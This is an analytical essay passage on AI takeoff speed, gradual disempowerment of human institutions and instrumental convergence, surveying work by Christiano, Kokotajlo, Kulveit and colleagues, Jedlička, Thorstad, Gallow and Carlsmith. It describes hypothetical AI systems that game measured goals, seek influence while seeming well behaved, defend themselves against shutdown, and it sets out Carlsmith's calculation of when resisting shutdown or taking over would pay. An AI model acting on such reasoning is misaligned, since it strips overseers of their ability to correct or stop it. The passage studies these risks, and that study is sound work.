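All of these percentages set aside anything people might do to slow AI down, including regulation, so they are not forecasts of a fast takeoff. A gradualist could accept every one of them and still expect a government or a worried company to step in. They would have to step in early, though. Even if *r* were below 1 and the explosion fizzled out, Forethought thinks AI might keep advancing at about its present pace for a year or so, starting from systems already able to do all of AI research.

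### Would the economy give a warning?

Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI could transform the world quickly, but he expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he argues that because many people are trying to build useful AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse system before anyone builds one that can transform the economy in a year. He expects people to use that earlier system too, and expects it to have large effects already.

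Christiano also answered the argument from evolution, which holds that AI could improve suddenly because humans far outstripped chimpanzees with only modest changes to the brain. He replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large gains may have been easy to make. AI companies deliberately look for useful abilities and should miss fewer such gains. This is a good reason to expect steadier progress in the abilities that companies sell, but a weaker one for abilities that nobody is trying to develop, such as deceiving a supervisor.

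Open Philanthropy, a funder that has published a framework for takeoff speeds, thinks the more important disagreement is about the period before human-level AI arrives. Society gets the practice that Brooks expects if hugely useful systems below human level are around for many years, but not if they are around for only a few months.

In a written debate with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky said he did not expect AI to affect the economy much until late, partly because regulation would stop it from transforming large industries. Cheap houses designed by an AI would still need planning permission, and an AI doctor would need a licence. Economic growth might stay close to normal while the systems in laboratories became very powerful. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* suggests that, if governments do keep AI out of housing and medicine, people will need another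 term for a world with very strong AI tools but without everyone getting rich.

Some of the best evidence for gradualism also supports this case. Slow adoption of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor describe in hospitals and air traffic control limits what AI can reach, but it also removes one of the warnings people would have acted on.

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that we should watch for the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, rather than economic growth. AI would cause both this loss and faster growth, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays, so anyone who expects the two to happen together has to explain why.

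AI might gain political power before it speeds up the whole economy, partly because of cost. To speed up the economy, AI has to do millions of jobs more cheaply than people. A single system might be enough to become the power behind a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Economic growth also requires new products, factories and years of testing, while political and military contests can end sooner. Kokotajlo notes that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

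A hostile AI might only have to neutralise the people who want to restrain it, as in another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, rather than win a contest of that kind. If its developers used a faulty safety method, many respected people will already be saying that the method worked and that the critics are paranoid, so the AI just has to support them. A system acting to preserve itself would have reason to do so. A system with orders to protect human life might argue instead that people would die if it were switched off, which could be true if it was running a hospital's intensive care unit. In either case, nobody would see a robot army or unusual growth figures.

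Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Non-European societies had lost much of their control long before then, which shows that power can shift before growth does. But the conquests took generations and were very visible to the people being conquered, so the example doesn't show that nobody would notice such a shift. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on it.

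He proposes to judge the speed of takeoff by five conditions before the point of no return. Takeoff is slower to the extent that small failures come before catastrophic ones, AI systems differ from one another, people are alarmed, several projects share the lead, and the world has already become strange. These conditions are closer than output to what gradualists care about, because they describe whether people would have a chance to learn. They also need not change in step with economic growth. A four-year doubling of the economy might come after control has already gone, or everyone might be alarmed by AI while growth is still at 3 per cent.

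### Hanson and the single project

The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky in 2008 over whether one project could suddenly pull ahead of everyone else. Based on earlier jumps in growth, such as the start of farming and of industry, Hanson thought that an economy now doubling about every fifteen years might one day double every few weeks or months. But he expected this to happen across the whole economy, with many firms trading with and copying one another, rather than inside a single machine in a basement.

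Hanson's main reason was that progress usually comes from many small improvements. He saw intelligence as a large collection of tools and knowledge, not one secret that a clever team might discover. A project that improved itself would have to outpace all other projects combined, and it would do better by buying their tools than by making everything itself. His example was Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of the computer mouse and hypertext, who hoped that his team's tools would help it build better tools, and so on. The tools were important and spread around the world, but Engelbart's team did not get far ahead of everyone else.

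Yudkowsky replied that a mind may be much simpler than everything it can learn. He later pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that surpassed the best Go players after days of practice against itself, without learning from human games. Hanson thought one board game was a poor guide to intelligence in general. Language models have since provided some evidence for both views. A fairly general training method produces an enormous range of skills, as Yudkowsky would expect, but the models learn from a vast store of human writing, and rival companies tend to stay close in capability, as Hanson would expect.

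Whether rivals would stay close during an explosion depends on *r*. Suppose two companies share nothing and follow the same path, but one starts six months earlier. If the first doubling takes six months and *r* is 2, the leader's software would be about a hundred times better than its rival's after just under 20 months. If *r* is 0.7, it would be only about one and a half times better. Leaks, hiring and published research would shrink both gaps. So Hanson's objection is strong if returns diminish quickly or ideas spread freely, and much weaker otherwise.

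Even if Hanson is right, a takeover might not need one runaway project. Kokotajlo observes that if AI skills do not arrive together, those useful in politics or war could come before those that speed up the economy. He also does not expect competition among AI systems to protect people. European empires, for example, fought one another while they were conquering other peoples.

### How the two cases compare

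Both sides accept that an AI needs power as well as ability, but fast-takeoff writers think a sufficiently capable system could take that power without anyone granting it. The simple model doesn't directly support this claim, because it describes software getting better at AI research. A thousandfold gain there does not by itself show that a system could persuade a general to hand over an army.

The permission needed to start an intelligence explosion in software is a company's decision to let AI do its research, and competition gives companies a reason to make that decision early. Gradualists say that people grant permission slowly and in public. This is often true for hospitals, power grids and courts, and an intelligence explosion in software would not change it overnight.

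The claim that weaker machines come first still holds in a fast takeoff, but it is much less reassuring. With *r* at 2 and a first doubling of six months, software passes through every level on the way to becoming a thousand times better, yet the last five of the ten doublings take about three months in total. An AI ordered to keep people safe might at first nag them about their medicines, and its developers would correct it. If it began to interpret the order differently only when it became able to control people, the developers would have only weeks to notice. The same is true of a system that began to resist being switched off only when it had a chance of succeeding.

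The last difference is in people's ability to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the history of the twentieth century running ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and John F. Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Nikita Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour limit on the real decision would have led to a riskier course. AI advisers might help people think faster, but committees would still have to meet, and a government that doubted its AI would also have to doubt the AI's advice.

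Forethought wants people to prepare in advance. It suggests that companies measure how fast their software is improving, tell trusted outsiders, and promise not to let the pace rise beyond some limit, such as five times the recent rate, without stronger safeguards. Rules that count only chips would miss much of the progress, because software would keep improving on the same chips. Proposals like these partly support the gradualist's objection, since people can respond to a rapid change if they have agreed beforehand what to do. But they also imply that waiting to see what happens may not work.

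In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk magazine in November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo and colleagues from both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best humans, while being faster and cheaper. Before then, automating one part of AI research would mostly shift the delay to another part. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived and came into use within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would then conclude that their framework had failed or was no longer useful.

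The disagreement is largely about how strong AGI could be developed. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can develop it in a laboratory alone, because the system would have to learn from repeated use in the real world, which would limit the pace. The *AI 2027* team thinks automated research could produce it much faster. When the statement appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, and those of his co-authors Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen were 2035 and 2033. None of the five thought it was likely before 2029.

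Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* camp about permission more than their reputations suggest. Both camps say that alignment remains unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that nobody should give current systems autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. But *AI 2027* treats solving alignment as essential, on the expectation that outside restrictions will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment helps but expect other forms of control to keep working. Both camps also say that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and they want companies to report quickly on their systems' abilities and safety incidents.

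Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who brought the group together, wanted to find a firm disagreement about the next few years. He and members of both camps looked for one at a two-day workshop in July 2025 but failed. The lack of a firm disagreement made a joint statement possible, but it also means that several uneventful years would fit either view. The group has been working on measurements that could distinguish the two futures earlier.

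## The case that society makes the changes itself and loses control

Firms, governments and households could lose control of their civilisation by handing work and decisions to AI over many years, each time for a sensible reason such as lower costs or shorter queues. So even if gradualists are right that large social changes would come first, they may be wrong to find that reassuring.

Society could lose control this way even if nothing goes wrong with the machines. The gradualist argument depends on faults appearing while the stakes are low, so that people learn to hold back. But a hospital whose AI schedules operations well has no reason to hold back, and the hospital next door has a reason to buy the AI too.

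### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures have broadly given people what they want. People influence these institutions deliberately, through actions such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the institutions can't run without people. They think the second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

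In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. A customer can buy a coffee in most cities because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer has money because someone pays for the customer's work. None of these people has to care about the others. If AI did all this work more cheaply, workers would by default stop being paid, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

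Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may differ from earlier machines, which replaced workers while new jobs appeared. A calculator does the arithmetic but still needs a person who knows which sum to do, whereas AI may be able to do both. Their argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in nearly all mental work. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept that premise, because they expect people to keep the work of directing and overseeing AI. If AI does become such a substitute, wages may be a poor warning sign. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks.

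States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants skilled taxpayers has to pay for schools, and one that wants a motivated army has to offer something to its soldiers' families. Even a dictator needs police officers, who come from the population they control and can refuse to fire on it. Automated forces would not refuse for that reason, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began.

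Culture has depended on people to spread beliefs and customs, so those that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear too. If AI systems write, recommend and respond to much of what circulates, a harmful ideology could keep spreading however badly its human followers fared. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes on the paper, accepts this point.

One small example dates from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody, occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

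### A state that lives on AI profits

Taxes are the clearest example of how a harmless-looking change could weaken people's influence. Suppose a state collects $100 billion a year in taxes, $80 billion from wages and $20 billion from company profits. Over twenty years AI takes over most work, the economy grows, and tax revenue doubles. The state now collects $20 billion from wages and $180 billion from profits, nearly all earned by companies that run AI.

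| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| From wages | $80 billion | $20 billion |
| From company profits | $20 billion | $180 billion |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of wages disappears | 8% | 1% |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of profits moves abroad | 2% | 9% |

Nobody has rigged an election or repealed a right, and the state can afford to pay every citizen a comfortable income. But a general strike would once have frightened the finance ministry and now barely affects it, while a threat by one large AI company to move its data centres abroad is an emergency. The government also has less financial reason to fund schools, because educated workers no longer bring in much tax revenue.

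The payments to citizens replace lost wages, but people who used to fund the state now depend on it for their income. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the economic remedy works only as long as the state continues to serve people, and the state has lost one of its reasons to do so. They compare this situation to that of rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

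Norway is a counterexample. It has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy, probably in part because it was a stable one before it found the oil. So a change in revenue doesn't determine how a state will behave, and voters could still vote out a government that neglected them. But Norway still taxes its people and needs them to work, and oil can't police the streets, draft laws or advise ministers. AI might do all of these things, which would reduce several of the ways the state depends on its citizens at about the same time.

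### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions' influence on one another can spread harm as well as correct it. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both lawmakers and public attitudes.

In the state that depends on AI companies for most of its revenue, ministers can't easily refuse when those companies ask for looser rules. Looser rules let firms replace more workers, which further increases the AI companies' share of state revenue. The public there might object, but it gets much of its news and conversation through AI systems, and companies with large investments in AI already own most of the biggest social media sites. If the state could control what those systems say, it would also have more power over its critics. More direct power for voters would leave the state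 more exposed to whoever shapes public opinion.

In the worst case, people lose the means to live. AI systems could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and markets might stop producing what people can no longer afford. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, believes there is a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, though this is his personal estimate rather than a calculation.

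This account describes the direction of the pressures but not their strength. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. They don't yet know what levels would be dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control in armed forces may go undetected until people have already ceded authority, and calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment. Without one, the theory is hard to test, and people living through such a process would struggle to prove it was happening.

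Better-behaved AI might help, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would be enough, because society can drift even while each AI system follows its instructions. A company's AI can obey the company and still help it lobby against the public. If everyone had an honest AI adviser, they could ask it where their institutions were heading, but the advice would be of little use if they had lost the means to act on it.

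### Getting what we measure

Paul Christiano described a similar loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). He begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. A campaign can test thousands of messages to see which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use trial and error to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would be good for him, because nobody can score the answer quickly. AI makes trial and error much more powerful, so it advances easily measured goals more than the others.

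Suppose a city judges its police by the number of complaints and by how safe residents say they feel. An AI that runs the force might at first reduce crime. Later it might improve the scores more easily by hiding failures, discouraging complaints and manipulating residents. People would notice some of this and choose better measures, but Christiano expects the system to eventually become too complicated for them to correct. They would need AI to find the mistakes, and that AI would also be pursuing easily measured goals. This resembles protective control, because an AI ordered to protect residents ends up intimidating them into feeling safe.

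In the second half of Christiano's story, some AI systems seek influence. Training rewards systems that perform well, and a system that wanted influence would perform well to get it. Tests for good behaviour would reward it for seeming well behaved. Such systems would make themselves useful for years, and people would promote them. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, several might stop cooperating at once because people could no longer recover from the failure. Christiano also imagines a quieter ending, in which generals find that nobody carries out their order and that their emergency response relies on the same machines.

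Christiano also mentions a law enforcement system that seizes resources and defends itself when people try to shut it down. It can do this because people have already put it in charge of law enforcement, so their permission gives it the means to take over. Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems.

In a comment on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that it was misleading to see the story as free of violence, as some readers had. He argued that any effective army would by then consist of robots, so humans who objected would face a force they couldn't defeat. The handover may therefore be peaceful only because nobody has yet tried to reverse it.

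### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

People might also lose control through visible failures. Kasirzadeh illustrates her accumulative hypothesis with "the perfect storm MISTER", a thought experiment set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By then AI assistants manage homes and cities, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. Criminals break into these devices, at first to steal identities and later to link large numbers of them into networks that attack power grids. Fake images and messages become so common that people can't verify the news or trust a letter from a friend. Firms have automated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, too fast for workers to retrain. Governments expand surveillance, then expand it further when citizens resist.

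None of these problems has to be fatal, but they make one another worse. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. She uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to explain how the process could end in collapse. An electrical grid can absorb the failure of one power station when the others have spare capacity, but if they are already close to their limits, each failure overloads the next station.

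Her scenario gives far more warning than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. People would see break-ins, blackouts and unemployment for years. They might still treat these as separate problems for the police, the electricity regulator and the labour ministry, with nobody responsible for the combined damage. The scenario illustrates such a chain of events but doesn't establish how likely it is. A society that repaired each kind of damage faster than it built up would never reach the collapse.

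### Does competition leave room to refuse?

This view rests largely on the claim that people who refuse to delegate to AI will lose to people who do. *Takeover Not Required*, a single-author essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One firm studies every recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows its AI blindly. If the AIs reliably trade better than people, the second firm makes much more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

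The example depends on the word "reliably". In 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour and nearly destroyed it. Careless firms suffer in competition when the damage comes quickly and falls on them, as it did with the self-driving car company Cruise. A firm that adds a little to a general loss of human influence faces no such penalty, because that harm comes later and everybody shares it.

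Some history also supports the essay. Early safety researchers argued about how strictly developers would isolate powerful AI, and assumed that nobody would simply connect it to the internet. Developers now routinely let models write and run code, and other firms rush to connect the models to their own tools and databases, because doing so works.

The pressure may be stronger between countries, because no government stands above them to enforce a common rule. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a modern army without AI would be outmatched, so governments will come to depend on automated defence through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". Their own advice shows how hard this dependence is to resist. Although they want people to keep meaningful control, they recommend some of the steps that they think could end it, calling AI-enabled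 weapons and the careful use of AI in military command increasingly essential to a country's strength.

Laws can relieve the pressure by binding every competitor. If all trading firms had to review their AI's decisions, no firm would lose business by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues support mandatory oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps. They quote MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory". Firms have more reason to get around a rule when it costs them more money, and a country that gave up the gains from AI could fall behind its rivals.

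That doesn't describe every institution. Air traffic control has kept its old technology for decades because no rival can take its customers. Even there, the desire to save money might have the same effect as competition. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will come to see human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. Still, only a few countries lead AI development, and an agreement between two or three of them would remove much of the pressure. Competition therefore puts those who refuse at a disadvantage, and a much greater one if they refuse alone, but it doesn't make refusal impossible.

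### What would make a handover irreversible

A government that regretted delegating to AI could in principle take its authority back, but Hendrycks and colleagues compare the difficulty of doing so to that of switching off a power grid. Once food, wages and medicine depend on automated systems, and people have lost the skills to run things themselves, stopping the machines cuts off everyone's livelihood.

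Removing AI also does more harm with each improvement it brings. MIRI's essay describes a hospital that saves a hundred lives a week and, after adopting AI, saves two hundred. Removing the AI would only return the hospital to a standard that everybody recently accepted, but it would now look like killing a hundred patients a week. Doctors and patients' families would argue for keeping the AI, so it would not have to plead for its own survival. In practice, the hospital might keep most of the benefit by going back to an older, better understood system, but only if somebody has kept that system running and the staff can still use it.

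Large shutdowns also need agreement. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics warned of lost production and danger to life, and President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute. The MIRI author concludes that "we can just shut it down" is not a real option in a crisis. But people will bear more for their own safety than for a tribute. In 2020 governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks because of a virus. They had strong evidence of the danger, though, and people kept the electricity and computers they used to cope.

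Christiano gave a further reason in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once AI systems do most of the world's work, almost everyone "doing anything in the world", including the AI systems, will oppose returning to the old arrangement and will be able to stop it. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he added that very few humans may by then understand the most important fields. For example, a legislature could vote to take back control of the banks and find nobody able to run them.

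These obstacles build up at different speeds, so there may be no single day when the handover becomes permanent. Skills can disappear within a generation, while a treaty or an emergency law might restore legal authority in weeks. Reversal is easiest while people can still do the work, the older systems still exist, and humans still control the police and the army.

### Would people let it happen?

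Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, thinks these scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. His August 2026 paper examines the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. Both describe feedback, in which the effects of a change act back on its causes. He objects that feedback in their scenarios only increases the risk, and that they omit the kind that slows a process down, such as a backlash that grows with the harm. As a result, people in the scenarios look on while society heads for disaster, and technology seems to drive history on its own.

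He has many historical examples of people who actively resisted new technology. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. He expects the movement to grow, because many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise.

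People also act on what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to escape control could change politics long before any AI could escape. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". The technological singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI development passes a decisive threshold. A social singularity is a break in society that occurs when people expect that threshold and react strongly enough to redirect AI's development, use or regulation. It could come first, and might prevent the technological singularity that people expected.

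He expects people to react differently. Those whose incomes depend on AI might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", while those who lose work or independence might become "anti-AI radicals". Personal attachment could deepen the split. He cites an experiment in which children bonded with wordless robots within days and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. People who grow up with such companions might defend them, and others might rebel against machines that watch and direct them. Countries will differ as well. The European Union regulates more strictly than the United States, and China's ruling party tightly controls companies and public debate. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be as global and permanent as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

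Jedlička somewhat overstates what the scenarios omit. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, citizens resist surveillance, and she allows for local recoveries on the way to collapse. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but expect automated security forces to defeat them. A stronger form of Jedlička's criticism is that neither account does enough to show why resistance should lose every time, in every country, including in the early years when governments still need their citizens.

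A defender could cite *What failure looks like*, where Christiano expects popular movements for reform but thinks they will be poorly aimed, because people sense that something is wrong without understanding the cause. He also expects some states to slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. Backlash can also speed up the handover, because a government that fears riots has a reason to buy more surveillance, and two hostile blocs may each turn to AI to defeat the other.

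The defender's best answer is that mobilisation could come too late. The Hollywood writers had bargaining power because the studios still needed them. A strike by people whose work machines already do better would cost their employers nothing. In the example of the state that lives on AI profits, the same protest loses most of its financial force over twenty years. Mobilisation can therefore stop gradual disempowerment if it comes while people still have something to withhold, and both Jedlička and the scenarios' defenders have to justify their view of whether it would.

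Jedlička doesn't claim that it must. He accepts that the Luddites and the Swing rioters often had little lasting direct effect, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it attacked. He also allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. His argument makes a smooth and universal slide into powerlessness seem less likely, but it gives little support to gradualists such as Brooks, who imagined people calmly adjusting their machines, because Jedlička's alternative includes revolutions and wars.

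### Is a voluntary handover enslavement?

Giving power away is different from having it taken, and in a reply to Kulveit and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might even be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost much of its influence because of the industrial revolution, and most people don't regard that as a tragedy.

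A society that let AI run its railways, and could take them back next year, would not be enslaved in any ordinary sense. It wouldn't be permanently disempowered either, since that would mean losing any realistic way to regain control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models in practice, makes a similar distinction for individuals. Deferring to an AI isn't disempowering in itself, but it can be if it distorts what people believe or value. The objection therefore holds wherever the transfer of control is voluntary and reversible.

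Both conditions are harder to meet than they sound. A firm may freely choose to automate its accounts, and a ministry its tax inspections, without anyone choosing a world in which people no longer matter to either. People who voted against each step, or who weren't yet born, didn't choose any of it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who uses the same history of the aristocracy as a warning. English landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs, so owning shares in AI companies might not protect people for long. The landowners at least lost power to other human beings, who needed food, clean air and fair courts as much as they did, whereas AI systems might need none of these.

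The handover would become enslavement if people tried to take their power back and the machines, or the institutions that relied on them, forced people to obey. Until somebody tried, a free arrangement and an enforced one could look the same. To find out which it had, a society would need to try taking back some real authority from time to time, while it could still survive failing.

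## Whether self-preservation can appear without anyone allowing it

Taking authority back from an AI system usually means switching it off, replacing it or changing it, all of which are harder if the system resists. If systems resist only when someone designs them to, people can avoid giving them a motive for a takeover, but resistance that arose from an ordinary task would not need anyone's permission.

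The argument that self-preservation can appear without anyone allowing it is called instrumental convergence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces it to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who pointed out in 2008 that even a robot that didn't care at all whether it lived or died would have to avoid death to carry out its task. The AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Bostrom lists survival among the sub-goals that are widely useful, along with keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and gaining resources.

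### Does somebody have to build it in?

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and the scientists Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, in a 2019 article for Scientific American, reply that intelligence doesn't by itself produce motives. People want to live because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. AI has no such ancestors, so on this view it would want to survive or dominate only if its designers gave it that drive.

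In *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, Fisher agrees that evolution explains the human fear of death. His robot vacuum returns to its charger without apparent panic, and an AI with a good backup would have little reason to fear being switched off. But he expects engineers to want some self-preservation, because a robot that ignored heat, collisions and flat batteries would waste money. People would then be permitting the motive for ordinary reasons. Fisher wants them to limit it, though he concedes that the limits may be no stricter than those that usually stop people from killing each other. He also thinks an AI without fear might still resist if it concluded that it had a right to exist.

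Pinker, Zador and LeCun are probably right about fear, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on fear. A chess program protects its queen, although nobody gave it any fondness for queens, because losing the queen makes losing the game more likely. But it doesn't protect its power supply, because it plans only about the board. Omohundro's argument therefore applies only to systems that can consider their own shutdown when they plan.

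### Useful to have, rational to pursue

Several philosophers think the argument is too quick to infer what an agent will do from what would help it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI may likewise have other goals that count against resisting. Most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world, and an AI that did pursue power might similarly not pursue enough of it to disempower humanity.

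In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applies this to shutdown. An existential catastrophe would ruin many goals, so an agent about to cause one would often have a reason to accept being shut down. To conclude that it would resist anyway, one has to assume that it cares little about human welfare or cares much more about something else. Writers who expect takeover often assume this because they doubt that training can reliably make a system care about the right things. Thorstad objects that they need to defend the assumption separately, since it doesn't follow from the usefulness of survival.

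Thorstad gives one piece of evidence that today's systems understand the limits on a goal. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer quickly and gave everyone tumours so it could run more trials. When Thorstad suggested this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it will do when it has tools and a task to finish.

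Another difficulty is what it means to "promote" a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of this, and examines whether existing accounts can support it. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to come about.

### What if an AI's goals were random?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests Bostrom's claim mathematically. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are completely unknown, and represents this by choosing at random how much she values each way the world might turn out. If she faces a single choice between two options, such as staying on or shutting down, and has nothing to decide afterwards, she is equally likely to prefer either.

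The odds change when one option leads to further choices. Suppose shutting down leads to one outcome, while staying on lets Sia choose among three others. If there is no reason to expect her to favour any one of the four, she has a one in four chance of preferring shutdown and a three in four chance of staying on, even if she doesn't value survival itself. Gallow also finds that Sia tends to prefer options that leave less to chance and, in many simple cases, options that keep her present desires.

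He denies that this is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. Roulette offers more possible choices later, so the bias favours it even though it may kill her. He also stresses that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". A person asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

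Roulette is an unusual case, though. Staying on normally leaves a system more choices than being switched off, so Gallow's result gives Omohundro's argument modest support there. The support is only modest because it comes from counting outcomes, and the count depends on how one describes them. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a similar theorem: under most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards, keeping options open is better than shutting down. Thorstad replies by replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem favours going there. Either people can make AI safe by offering it Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much like being off, in which case counting states does little to predict what it will do.

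Training does not produce goals at random. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar showed in 2023 that an agent would probably avoid shutdown in some new situations if every set of rewards consistent with its training were equally likely. Thorstad finds that assumption implausible, because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. Models do generalise in this way, but they can also generalise bad habits.

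There is a similar dispute about whether an AI would resist changes to its goals. An agent that wants to make paperclips seems to have a reason to stop people from changing that goal, since it would then make fewer. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI could be perfectly rational and still let its developers retrain it.

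### Carlsmith's conditions

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has defended the argument from power-seeking, sets out conditions under which it would be rational for an AI to try to take over. He also applies them to lesser acts, such as interfering with shutdown.

Some of the requirements concern the AI's ability to plan. It has to be able to make plans, act on them in the case at hand, and stick to them long enough to carry them out. It also has to consider taking over as an option, which most people don't do when they pursue an everyday goal such as getting coffee.

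The AI must also care about bringing about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough for power to be useful. An AI that has five minutes to deliver coffee gains nothing from taking over if that would take longer. Carlsmith considers this a weak point in the classic arguments, which often assume that an AI will care about the whole future.

Finally, the attempt has to be better than the AI's best harmless alternative. This depends on how good that alternative is, how much the AI would gain from success, how much it objects to what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. Suppose an AI values its best harmless option at 10, success at 12 (after subtracting anything it dislikes doing) and failure at −50. With a probability of success *p*, the attempt is worth

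12*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 62*p* − 50.

This is more than 10 only if *p* is above about 97 per cent. If success were worth 100 instead, a probability above 40 per cent would be enough. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments largely avoid this calculation by assuming an AI so powerful that it could take over easily and in many ways.

The conditions are easier to meet for resisting shutdown. An AI that cares only about an unfinished task may see no value in stopping, the harmless option. It may also lose nothing if it resists and fails, since it would be off either way. Even a small chance of success could then be enough reason to resist, unless the AI objects to disobeying people or expects a failed attempt to have worse consequences than shutdown. It doesn't need to care about the distant future, since a task with ten minutes left gives it a reason to stay on that long.

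### The off-switch game

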